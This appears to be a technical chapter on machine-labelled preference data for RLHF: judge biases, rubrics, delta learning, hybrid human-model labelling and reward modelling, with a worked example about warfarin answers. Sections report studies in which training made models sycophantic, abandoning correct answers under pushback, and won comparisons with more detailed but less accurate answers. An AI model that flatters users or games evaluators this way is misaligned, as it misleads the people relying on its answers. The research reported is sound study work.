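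Either way the label is wrong, since answer 3 could put a patient in hospital. Swapping the answers removed the effect of their order, but the judge favoured the page in both positions. Its written explanation may suggest why, though it isn't proof. If the explanation cites the detail and never mentions food, the developer can tell the judge to check every safety claim before comparing anything else. If it addresses the claim about food and accepts it, the judge probably lacks the knowledge, and the developer needs to put a drug reference in the prompt or ask a pharmacist. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

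### When the verdict flips

Now suppose the judge compares answer 3 with answer 1, the vague refusal. It gives answer 3 a preference of 0.70 when answer 3 comes first, but only 0.40 when the refusal does, so it picks whichever answer comes first. Averaging the two orders gives answer 3 a preference of 0.55.

An average of 0.55 could also come from scores of 0.56 and 0.54, which would mean the judge rates the answers as about equally good and the order barely affects its scores. The mean alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is worth storing both scores.

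The developer then has three options. Lee and colleagues averaged the two verdicts on every pair, which gave flipped pairs a soft label near 0.5. Dropping flipped pairs is also easy, and loses little if the two answers are about equally good, but dropping them all could leave a dataset of easy cases. The third option is to send the pair to a person, which makes sense here because the choice between a useless refusal and a dangerous page depends on the developer's policy. The developer can then add that person's decision to the judge's instructions. Lambert reports that in recent research the best mixtures used people for hard pairs and a model for most of the rest.

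Some judges change their preference more often than others when the two answers are swapped. On a summarisation task, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, the Small version for 21% and the Extra-Small version for 56%. In those pairs, the Large model picked the first answer 94% of the time, while the two smaller ones nearly always picked the second. So a developer can't assume that a new judge will favour the same position as the last one, and dropping the inconsistent pairs could remove half the data if the judge is weak.

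### How much the prompt matters

Lee and colleagues tested their prompts by how often the judge model's label matched a human's. Asking for reasoning and giving more detailed instructions raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%. For helpfulness, the best prompt raised agreement by 1.3 points. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and adding eight to the detailed summarisation prompt cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement.

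The size of the judge mattered much more. On the same task, agreement was 78.0% for the Large model, 73.8% for the Small and 62.7% for the Extra-Small. These summarisation figures probably overstate typical agreement, because the test kept only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against having the judge reason first. Qwen3 235B scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5, and reasoning made it overconfident. For 88% of prompts, it put practically all its probability on a single score for every quality of both answers. It gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score 73.5% of the time with reasoning and 76.7% without, and labelling was about 15 times faster without reasoning.

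However, that comparison counts ties as failures. With reasoning, the judge tied on 11.3% of pairs and ranked only about 15% the wrong way round. Without reasoning, it had no ties and ranked about 23% the wrong way round. A developer who can discard ties might therefore still prefer the reasoning judge, while one who wants graded soft labels or needs a verdict on every pair has good reason to leave the reasoning out. In either case, it's worth plotting the judge's probabilities, because if they are nearly all 0 or 1, the "soft" labels are effectively hard labels.

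### Judging against written principles

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's two-stage method from 2022, gives the judge a list of written principles. In the first stage, as Lambert describes it, the model answers a prompt, then repeatedly samples a principle such as "Is the answer truthful?" and revises its latest answer to follow it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the prompt and the last revision. If the model started from answer 3, one round might remove the assurance about food and another might cut the lecture on how each drug works. This stage produces demonstrations but no preference pairs.

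The second stage produces the preference pairs. A judge model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labelled A and B, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Early versions took the preference directly from the probabilities the judge assigned to "A" and "B", while newer judges usually write an explanation before choosing.

The principles are attractive because anyone can read them and argue about them. If the developer decides that the model refuses too often, it can rewrite a sentence and run the judge again, whereas a human project would have to retrain its annotators and pay for new labels. But principles can conflict just as annotators' criteria do, so the label for answers 1 and 3 can depend on which principles are in the prompt. A principle that favors true answers also doesn't give the judge the knowledge of pharmacology it needs to recognize them.

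### Scoring several answers on separate qualities

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, one of the best-known machine-labelled datasets, by having GPT-4 score answers instead of comparing them. For each of about 64,000 prompts, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score, and gave a short rationale. It saw all four answers together, which was meant to keep its scoring consistent.

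For the warfarin answers, the scores might look like this:

| | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Answer 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |

Answers 1 and 3 tie for opposite reasons, which a single overall score would have hidden. The developer can also change the weighting without running the judge again. If truthfulness counts double, answer 1 scores 3.4 and answer 3 scores 2.8.

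Developers usually pair the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three, as they do with human ratings, so some pairs have similar scores.

The variety of models in the pool matters as much as the scoring. Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same families so that answers in one style would sometimes win and sometimes lose. If every good answer came from a model that often used bullet points, a model trained on the labels would learn that bullet points are good.

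To check the labels, three students compared 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. Guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 did less well on coding, maths and logic. When an expert worked out the correct answers to those questions, the resulting tally of wins and losses was close to the students' but not to GPT-4's.

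### Choosing which pairs to label

UltraFeedback pays for four judgements per prompt and uses two. Melikidze and colleagues try to choose the two answers first. Their system works through prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open-weight models each answer the prompt.
2. A small reward model predicts a score for every answer, with a range showing how uncertain it is.
3. A selection rule picks two answers.
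4. The judge scores those two, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer.
5. The reward model trains on the labels so far, which improves its predictions for the next batch.

One selection rule, DeltaUCB, looks for the pair of answers that could plausibly have the widest gap in quality. It subtracts the bottom of one answer's predicted range from the top of another's and picks the pair with the largest result. Suppose the predicted scores are 0 ± 0.5 for answer 1, 1.5 ± 0.5 for answer 2 and 0.5 ± 2 for answer 3. Answers 1 and 2 have the most widely separated predictions, but the gap between them could be at most 2.5. Answer 2 could score as high as 2 and answer 3 as low as −1.5, a gap of 3.5. The rule therefore sends answers 2 and 3 to the judge, since a correct label would help most for that pair.

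This preference for wide gaps suits policy training because a policy learns from the contrast between the two answers, and two excellent answers offer little contrast. Close pairs were the most informative in the simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, but they were ranking a fixed set of items. Melikidze and colleagues tried three established methods for finding the best answer or reducing uncertainty, and all three did worse than random pairing when used to train policies with DPO.

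Their own rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data, though every prompt still needs answers from 30 models. The small reward model was built on an existing one already trained on other people's preference data, so the reduction in labels will probably be smaller in a language or specialism that no reward model covers.

### Labelling by model size, with no judge

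Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) label pairs without a judge in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In their approach, called delta learning, a larger model writes one answer, a smaller model from the same family writes the other, and the larger model's answer counts as chosen. GPT-4o agreed with this rule on 80.5% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The rule is free, while GPT-4o's labels for the Tülu 3 preference data cost around $10,000.

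Answers from two small models can improve a better one, and a toy experiment helps to explain how. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired answers, far beyond the number of headings in either. This effect is encouraging when the preferred answers are more accurate, but alarming when the difference is a trait like the number of headings.

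The two models have to differ enough in the quality of their answers. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The benefit grew with the average gap in score up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse. They guess that both answers were far better than anything the policy could write, and that training made good behaviour less likely by lowering the probability of the rejected answer.

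The smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, even though the larger model is better on average. For maths reasoning, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, reintroduced a judge to find the pairs with the widest gaps in quality. Training on 5,000 of those pairs worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how a developer can combine these methods. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two preference datasets:

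- The *Think* models, which reason at length before answering, used 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. The team filtered the chosen answers for unwanted topics and for mentions of the wrong model's identity, but left the rejected ones alone, since a bad rejected answer can still provide a useful contrast.
- The *Instruct* models, which answer directly, used pairs labelled by size together with pairs labelled by a judge, and the team found that the two kinds complemented each other. They added multi-turn conversations and a filter on pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, to encourage concise replies.

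The Think data relied on model size alone partly because few open models showed their reasoning, so there was no varied pool for a judge to choose from. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that using one fixed pair of models has a drawback, because their writing habits can reveal the label.

### Rubrics with must-pass items and weights

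A rubric replaces the judge's general instructions with criteria for one prompt. Lambert gives an example of a prompt for having a model write rubrics for science questions. Each rubric has 7 to 20 items, and each item has a title, a description and a weight. Essential, important and optional items add points, and "pitfalls" subtract one or two points.

The warfarin rubric from earlier gives five points for the bleeding warning and two for the pharmacist advice. Suppose it also treats the false claim about food as a pitfall and deducts two points. Answer 2 then scores 7, answer 1 scores 0, and answer 3 scores 3 if its mention of bleeding earns full marks. Answer 3 is dangerous, but it ranks above the useless refusal in answer 1 because the points for mentioning bleeding exceed the deduction for the false claim.

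A must-pass item prevents this. Lambert's other example separates "hard rules", which an answer has to satisfy, from softer principles about quality. One way to apply hard rules is to score any answer that breaks one as zero. If the warning and the absence of false reassurance are both hard rules, answers 1 and 3 get zero and answer 2 still wins. But the rubric can then no longer rank the two failures, and a batch in which every answer breaks a rule yields no preference pairs. A sensible compromise is to keep hard rules for errors that good quality elsewhere can't make up for, and use weights for everything else.

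Rubrics suit questions where an expert could list what a good answer must contain, and they show why an answer lost. But the model that writes the rubric may overlook the same errors as the judge, in which case the rubric won't list the pitfall that matters.

### Scoring each answer during training

All these methods can produce pairs for a reward model to learn from. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the pairs and the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the policy writes an answer during training, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10 on the spot. As with pairs, the code reads probabilities, this time for each possible score, and takes the weighted average:

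$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge gives answer 2 a probability of 0.2 for a score of 7, 0.5 for 8 and 0.3 for 9, the probability-weighted average score is 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1. The code then rescales this to between −1 and 1 to get the reward. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is about 0.58.

The weighted average helps distinguish between answers because judges tend to concentrate their ratings on a few high numbers. Two answers may both have 8 as their most likely score, while their averages are 7.8 and 8.3. When Melikidze and colleagues' judge scored on the five-point scale without reasoning first, whole-number scores tied 14.7% of the time and weighted averages never did. Unless the judge's vocabulary has a single token for "10", the probability of "1" will include some of the probability of "10".

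The main argument for direct scoring is that, unlike a reward model, the judge doesn't rely on a set of training answers that goes out of date as the policy changes. The judge also sees only one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap. However, it has to run on every answer the policy writes, perhaps millions of them. A developer who labels pairs once can use a very large judge, but Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model for direct scoring to save computation.

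### Known biases and what to do about them

Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias in pairs, but it is less practical when the judge sees four answers together, as in UltraFeedback, because four answers have 24 possible orders. Shuffling the answers for every prompt takes less computation. This doesn't correct individual labels, but it stops the bias from consistently favouring one model's answers.

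Bias toward longer answers needs a different remedy, since changing an answer's position doesn't change its length. Curci and colleagues list length and formatting among the superficial features that sway judges. The developer can tell the judge not to reward extra length, then test whether the instruction works. For example, the developer can repeat the warning in answer 2 in three different ways, without adding any information, and have the judge compare the padded version with the original. If the judge prefers the padded version, the instruction hasn't worked.

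A filter like Olmo 3's is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the judge, but it can discard correct labels along with wrong ones. It would remove the pair of answers 2 and 3, along with the wrong label of 0.625. But it would also have removed the pair if the label had been correct, losing an example that could teach the policy to prefer a short true answer to a long false one. It would be better to have the filter flag such pairs for a person to read.

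Judges also tend to favour their own outputs and, more generally, text that resembles them. Removing model names from the prompt doesn't help much, because the style remains. The obvious counter-measure is to use a judge from a model family that wrote neither answer, but some well-known datasets haven't done this. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them, and ActiveUltraFeedback used a Qwen judge on answers from a pool that included other Qwen models.

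If no neutral judge is available, a second judge from another model family can relabel a sample of the pairs. When Cui and colleagues evaluated their trained model, they had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and people judge the same 266 pairs. The model won 67% of the time on average according to GPT-4, 76% according to Claude and 64% according to people. The nine-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude is a warning that the choice of judge is affecting the labels, but it doesn't show which judge to trust. Only the human verdicts made it possible to tell that GPT-4's figure was closer to people's.

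## When machine labels can stand in for human ones

Agreement with human labels is only an indirect measure of how useful a machine judge's labels are. The developer wants a good policy, and labels that differ from people's on a quarter of pairs might still produce one. The direct test is to train one policy on machine labels and another on human labels, keep everything else as similar as possible, and have people compare the two policies' answers.

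### A direct comparison of trained policies

Lee and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2024. They had PaLM 2 Large relabel pairs from OpenAI and Anthropic datasets that already had human labels. For each of three tasks, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, then trained a policy against each. The reward models and policies were all versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

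For summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue, evaluators ranked answers to new prompts, without ties. Three people rated each set of answers. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy in each comparison, before and after a correction for length:

| Task and comparison | Raw | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: machine labels vs SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels vs SFT | 73% | 61% |
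| Summaries: machine vs human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: machine labels vs SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels vs SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: machine vs human labels | 52% | 50% |

The two kinds of label worked about equally well. This is a little surprising, because reward models trained on machine labels predicted human preferences on new pairs less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% for summaries, and 68% against 76% for helpful dialogue). Evidently a reward model can be somewhat less accurate and still train a policy that people like just as much.

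On harmless dialogue, evaluators marked each response as harmless or harmful, since many responses were equally safe and hard to rank. They judged 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on machine labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the SFT model. Noisy human labels may explain part of the gap between the first two, because the response pairs came from the Anthropic project in which researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time. But needless refusals also count as harmless, so Answer 1, the vague refusal to the warfarin question, would pass.

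For summaries, correcting for length removes more than half of both trained policies' advantage over the SFT model. Their summaries averaged about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

The models are also old, and the tasks were easy to judge. Everything needed to assess a summary is in the post, whereas assessing the warfarin answers requires knowledge of warfarin. A tie between human and machine labels on Reddit summaries is therefore weak evidence about medical questions.

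The Extra-Small model matched human labels less often than either larger model, but when it labelled the summaries itself, evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. Training one reward model on human and machine labels together gave no improvement over human labels alone (71% against 74%, not a statistically significant difference). Later projects therefore tried to use human labels where they would help most.

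### Winning more comparisons with worse answers

A model can do better in preference comparisons while becoming less accurate. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Chinese and English model on labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Besides comparing responses, their evaluators marked a response as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and actually helpful. The trained policy scored 58.1% in comparisons with the SFT model, but the share of satisfactory responses fell from 62.9% to 58.3%.

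A policy can have a high win rate against the SFT model and still answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose the SFT model answers six questions out of ten correctly. Training makes five of those answers more detailed, which evaluators like, and adds a false claim to the sixth. The other four stay wrong and tie. The new policy has five wins, one loss and four ties, which is a 70% win rate if a tie counts as half a win, but it answers only five questions correctly.

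Li and colleagues saw this pattern when they read the responses. Both models gave $28.75 when asked for the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, but the trained model also showed its working and won the comparison. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the trained model went on to describe the whole poem and got it wrong.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels matched human judgements on 78% of pairs for open questions, 56% for maths and 48% for multiple-choice questions, the last of which is no better than chance. The model tended to favour the more detailed and better-presented answer, whether or not its result was correct.

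Their remedy, which gave the paper its name (hybrid RLAIF), changes how the judge handles questions with a known answer:

1. The judge extracts the final result from each response and compares it with the reference answer.
2. Every response with the right result beats every response with a wrong one.
3. The judge ranks the correct responses by their reasoning. Wrong responses tie with each other, and the reward model learns nothing from those ties.

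Label accuracy rose to 80% for maths and 82% for multiple choice. The resulting policy scored 56.9% against the SFT model, and 65% of its responses were satisfactory.

The human evaluation covered only 240 prompts, so the fall in satisfaction amounts to 11 responses and the later gain to five. The gain could easily be luck. The fall is better supported because the average score on four standard benchmarks also dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 in the middle of training, while the policy with checked answers stayed at 47.3. Current judges would get far more of the maths right than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but the same thing can still happen wherever a judge can't tell that a detailed answer is false. Answer 3 is a detailed answer with one false sentence.

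### A small gold set and a large silver one

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on what people add when machine labels are already plentiful. The team collected 40 million public preference pairs and trained its main reward models on the 26 million that passed checking. That was too many for people to label, so the team used a small human-labelled *gold set* to guide models in labelling a much larger *silver set*.

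The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with these steps:

1. People label pairs for the gold set. They have guidelines written for each pair, and must use a search engine for factual claims and have code run to see if it works. They may consult language models but have to make the final decision themselves.
2. A group of models labels pairs for the silver set. The prompt for each pair includes similar pairs from the gold set with people's verdicts, and the models' votes decide the label.
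3. The team trains a reward model on the silver set and tests it on the gold set.
4. The team then searches the pool of unchecked pairs for ones that resemble the reward model's mistakes, and these go to the models for labelling.

The last step retrieves eight similar pairs for each pair that the reward model gets wrong. For each pair it gets right, the step retrieves 8(1 − *p*) similar pairs, rounded up, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This means four pairs when *p* is 0.6 and one when it is 0.9.

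For example, an annotator who has looked up warfarin ranks answer 2 above answer 3 in the gold set. When the models label a similar pair about naproxen, their prompt includes that ranking, so one careful human label can influence many machine labels.

This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed tens of millions more without human labelling. The models relabelled a pair only if the best reward model disagreed with its existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check.

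To see which parts mattered, the team took a starting reward model and added preference pairs checked in different ways during the first round. Pairs checked by models alone raised the average score across several reward-model benchmarks by 0.1 points, and pairs checked by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the models similar gold examples gave 0.9 points more than having them label without examples.

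A separate experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Gain over a starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, with guidelines and a description of the task | 1.1 |
| The same, with search engines and other tools | 3.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4 points from human labels made without guidelines or tools are too few to count as a gain. Most of the benefit came from the guidelines and tools. An annotator without a drug reference is in much the same position as a judge without one, and both may pick answer 3.

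So the comparison is between well-equipped people and models without a search engine, and Liu and colleagues didn't report how a model judge with one would have done. They also ran these experiments on one round out of eight, and scored reward models rather than the policies trained with them. Still, their results on dataset size also favor checking the pairs. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 checked ones were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

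### Dividing the work between people and models

If human labels are worth paying for on only some pairs, the developer needs a way to find those pairs. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a router called HyPER that assigns each pair to a person or a model. They first collected about 10,000 pairs labelled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. This let them assemble datasets with different mixtures of human and machine labels, train a reward model on each and record its score.

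A regression then learned to predict the score from the kinds of pair that people had labelled, such as pairs with long prompts or very similar answers. Each prediction takes little compute, so the router can compare many mixtures of human and machine labels without training a reward model on each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

The best mixtures beat purely human and purely machine labels by 7–13% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The gain was only 2–3% when the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks. The smaller figure is the better guide to what a developer would gain, because the regression was trained to predict RewardBench scores, so the router chose mixtures that suited that test.

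Miranda (2024) reported in *Hybrid preferences*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, that a mixture with about 37% human labels outperformed the fully human-labelled dataset. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be just as hard for people as for models. The warfarin question raises a moderate safety concern, so a system that assigns prompts on this basis might well send it to a person, which would help only if that person could look up the interaction.

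Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, take a different approach. Their method has a model label everything, then looks for labels that are probably wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in every pair. The *margin* is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.
3. Pairs with the most negative margins have their labels flipped automatically. People label pairs just above these, where the margin is still low.
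4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the machine labels with high margins. Doubtful machine labels stay out.
5. The process repeats, and the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

A low margin suggests that a label may be wrong, because the reward model learns whatever pattern fits most of the labels. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers short correct warnings to long misleading pages, but in one pair it mistakenly chooses answer 3 over answer 2. The reward model might then score answer 3 at 0.5 and answer 2 at 2.0. The margin is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5, which puts the pair near the bottom of the list.

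Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, with human labels for 6% and 7% of the pairs. The reward models' agreement with people rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on dialogue, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries. They then trained policies with DPO and measured how often each beat the SFT model:

| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
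| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with likely errors labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting pairs for human labelling clearly beat choosing them at random for the same human effort. The human labels were also essential, since five rounds without any left agreement on dialogue almost unchanged, at 75.7%. The advantage over fully human labels is less certain, because it is only about two points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so its biases may have affected the results. The agreement figures also look high next to the 72–76% that Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained on human labels, reached on Anthropic's dialogue data, so the two tests may not be comparable.

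### What the labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a GPT-4 label cost $0.06, including a written explanation and a second run with the answers swapped. A human label for the same task cost $0.67 at Google Cloud's rates. At those prices, 100,000 pairs would cost:

| Scheme | Human labels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 100% | $67,000 |
| Routing each pair to a person or a model | 37% | about $28,600 |
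| A model labels all pairs and people correct likely errors | 6% | about $10,000 |
| Model only | 0% | $6,000 |

These totals leave out annotator training, guideline writing and computation. Computation matters for both mixed schemes because each has to train several reward models. Machine labels now often cost less than a cent each, so human labels account for nearly all the labelling cost of a mixed scheme. Human labels cost much more if the annotators are pharmacists.

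The cheapest improvement in any of these projects was checking answers against a reference. Li and colleagues paid ¥0.32 to have GPT-3.5 Turbo label nine responses to a prompt. Adding the answer check brought the cost to ¥0.35 and raised accuracy on maths from 56% to 80%. Labels from three people on a single pair cost ¥6.3. The check requires reference answers, which someone has to write if they don't already exist.

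### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Agreement among several machine judges may not make their labels a reliable substitute when human labels are scarce. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured agreement among people and among models on 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. Three doctoral students agreed with one another on 77–80% of pairs, while six models from different developers agreed with one another on 90–96%.

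High agreement and majority votes are good evidence only if the annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose three people each label 80% of pairs correctly and make independent mistakes on the rest. Any two of them agree on only 68% of pairs, but their majority vote is right on about 90%.

Suppose three models always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. The models agree on every pair, but their majority label is correct for only 80% of them. The human labelers agree much less often, but their combined labels are more accurate.

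We can't tell from the TaP figures which situation the six models were in. One student agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of pairs but with the other two students on only 79–80%. This could be because GPT-4 usually gave the consensus answer and each student sometimes made mistakes, or because that student happened to share GPT-4's preference for a certain style. The students could also call a tie, which gave them one more way to disagree.

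Deciding between these explanations requires a check from outside the group of judges, such as a reference answer or an expert. A panel of ordinary users isn't always enough, because people share biases too, such as the preference for longer summaries in Lee and colleagues' test.

RLTHF can also miss errors caused by shared bias. If GPT-4o consistently prefers pages like answer 3, the reward model learns that preference and gives the wrong labels large positive margins. Those labels then appear to be the most reliable in the dataset, so they are not selected for human correction. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the most confident labels first, but that sample is under 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, it would contain fewer than 100, perhaps with no question about drug interactions. A developer using this method should check a larger sample of confident labels,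 covering every topic where an error could hurt someone.

### Traits that no single pair reveals

So far the problem has been wrong labels. Machine-made pairs can also teach a policy something unwanted when the labels look right.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues studied how often Olmo 3 7B gave up a correct answer under pressure. They asked it 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with lines such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Later training with verifiable rewards didn't lower this rate.

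Nothing in the preference data seemed to teach the model to abandon correct answers. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of those showed a model abandoning a correct answer. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise from the user, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so the labels appeared to favour accuracy.

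The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. About half the data was the size-labelled pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and the 32B model was 22.5 times as likely as the 0.6B model to give in to pushback. Training on the contrast moved the policy toward the larger model's habits in general, including ones that weren't visible in the answers.

Blank and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on the size-labelled pairs. The policy gave in 35% of the time when trained with the original labels and 0.6% of the time when the small model's answers were the chosen ones. Across policies trained on 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results. Training only to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half the increase, so the contrast between the two answers also mattered.

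Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce the behaviour, and about 75,000 randomly chosen examples were enough to produce all of it. The trait was spread thinly across the data, so a reviewer could read thousands of pairs, agree with every label and still miss it.

Changing the source of the answers worked better. Pairs that a GPT judge had chosen from a pool of 23 models produced a much smaller increase. The original Tülu 3 data, also chosen by a judge from a varied pool, slightly reduced the behaviour. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen models rewrite the answers to the same prompts, the behaviour more than doubled. These results cover policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual question, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

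Style causes a related problem, and the October 2026 study by Curci and colleagues worked out how strongly the habits of a fixed pair of models reveal the label. Suppose the chosen model shows some feature in a share *p*₁ of its answers and the rejected model in a share *p*₂. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the answers, will identify the chosen one with accuracy

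$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_1 - p_2|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the chosen answer 80% of the time. More data from the same two models won't reduce this effect. The gap can also be larger within one subject than overall, for example when two models format maths answers differently.

The real gaps in length or formatting were large. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, whereas in a dataset where a judge compared answers from many models, the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. For another pair of models with almost no difference in length, a simple classifier could still use formatting to tell fairly well which model wrote a maths answer. For a third pair, it could do so perfectly.

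Policies trained on such data became good at telling chosen answers from rejected ones but improved little at the tasks. Training a small Olmo 2 model on the judged dataset raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while training on pairs from only two models lowered it by 0.1. Using answers from nine models without a judge gave better results than using two models for three of the four policies tested, but the results were still well below those from the judged data.

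Geng and colleagues had earlier found that two models could provide training data about as good as a judge's, so how well this shortcut works probably depends on the prompts, the two models and the policy. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the style differences directly, so it's unclear how much of the damage those differences caused. Even so, a developer who labels by model size should draw the answers from several models. It is also worth measuring any harmful trait, such as giving in to pushback, in both those models and the trained policy.

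### Choosing who should label a task

The best choice depends on what someone needs in order to recognise the better answer:

| Task | Who should label it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice, or code with tests | Compare results with a reference, then have a model rank the correct answers | Right results with bad reasoning |
| Summaries and rewriting, where the prompt contains the facts | A model | A preference for length or formatting |
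| Factual questions the judge may not be able to answer | A model with a reliable source, and people with search tools for doubtful cases | Errors among the confident labels |
| Moderate safety concerns, or several conflicting requirements | People with detailed guidelines | Whether the guidelines settle the hard cases |
| Medicine, law and other high-stakes advice | Trained experts | Whether experts agree, and why not |
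| Matters of taste or values | A sample of the people affected | Whether a majority label hides a split |

Before using a model to label a task's pairs, the developer should have suitable people label a few hundred of them, chosen at random. If the model's labels match theirs on 80% of 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. With only 20 pairs, it would be nearly 18 points. The developer should then compare the match rate with how often those people agree with one another. A rate of 78% is good if the people also agree 78% of the time, but poor if they agree 95% of the time.

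The disagreements need reading as well as counting. If the judge chose the longer answer in 50 of its 60 disagreements with people, its errors are systematic, and training on more of its labels will make the policy worse in a predictable way. If the disagreements show no pattern and none of the judge's choices would hurt anyone, its labels are probably good enough for that task.

If a prompt falls under more than one row, the developer can split the judgement, as Coyne recommends. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist could rule out the dangerous answers and a model could choose the clearest of the rest.

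## Training and testing the reward model

A preference dataset records which of two answers a labeler preferred, but policy training needs a score for any single answer, including answers that nobody has compared. Most reward models learn to score answers from these comparisons using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

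The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength *p*. The chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

With strengths of 73 and 27, the first item wins 73% of the time. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his RLHF course, derives the version that reward models use by writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score *r* can be any number, as a neural network's output can. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ leaves only the difference between the scores:

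$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

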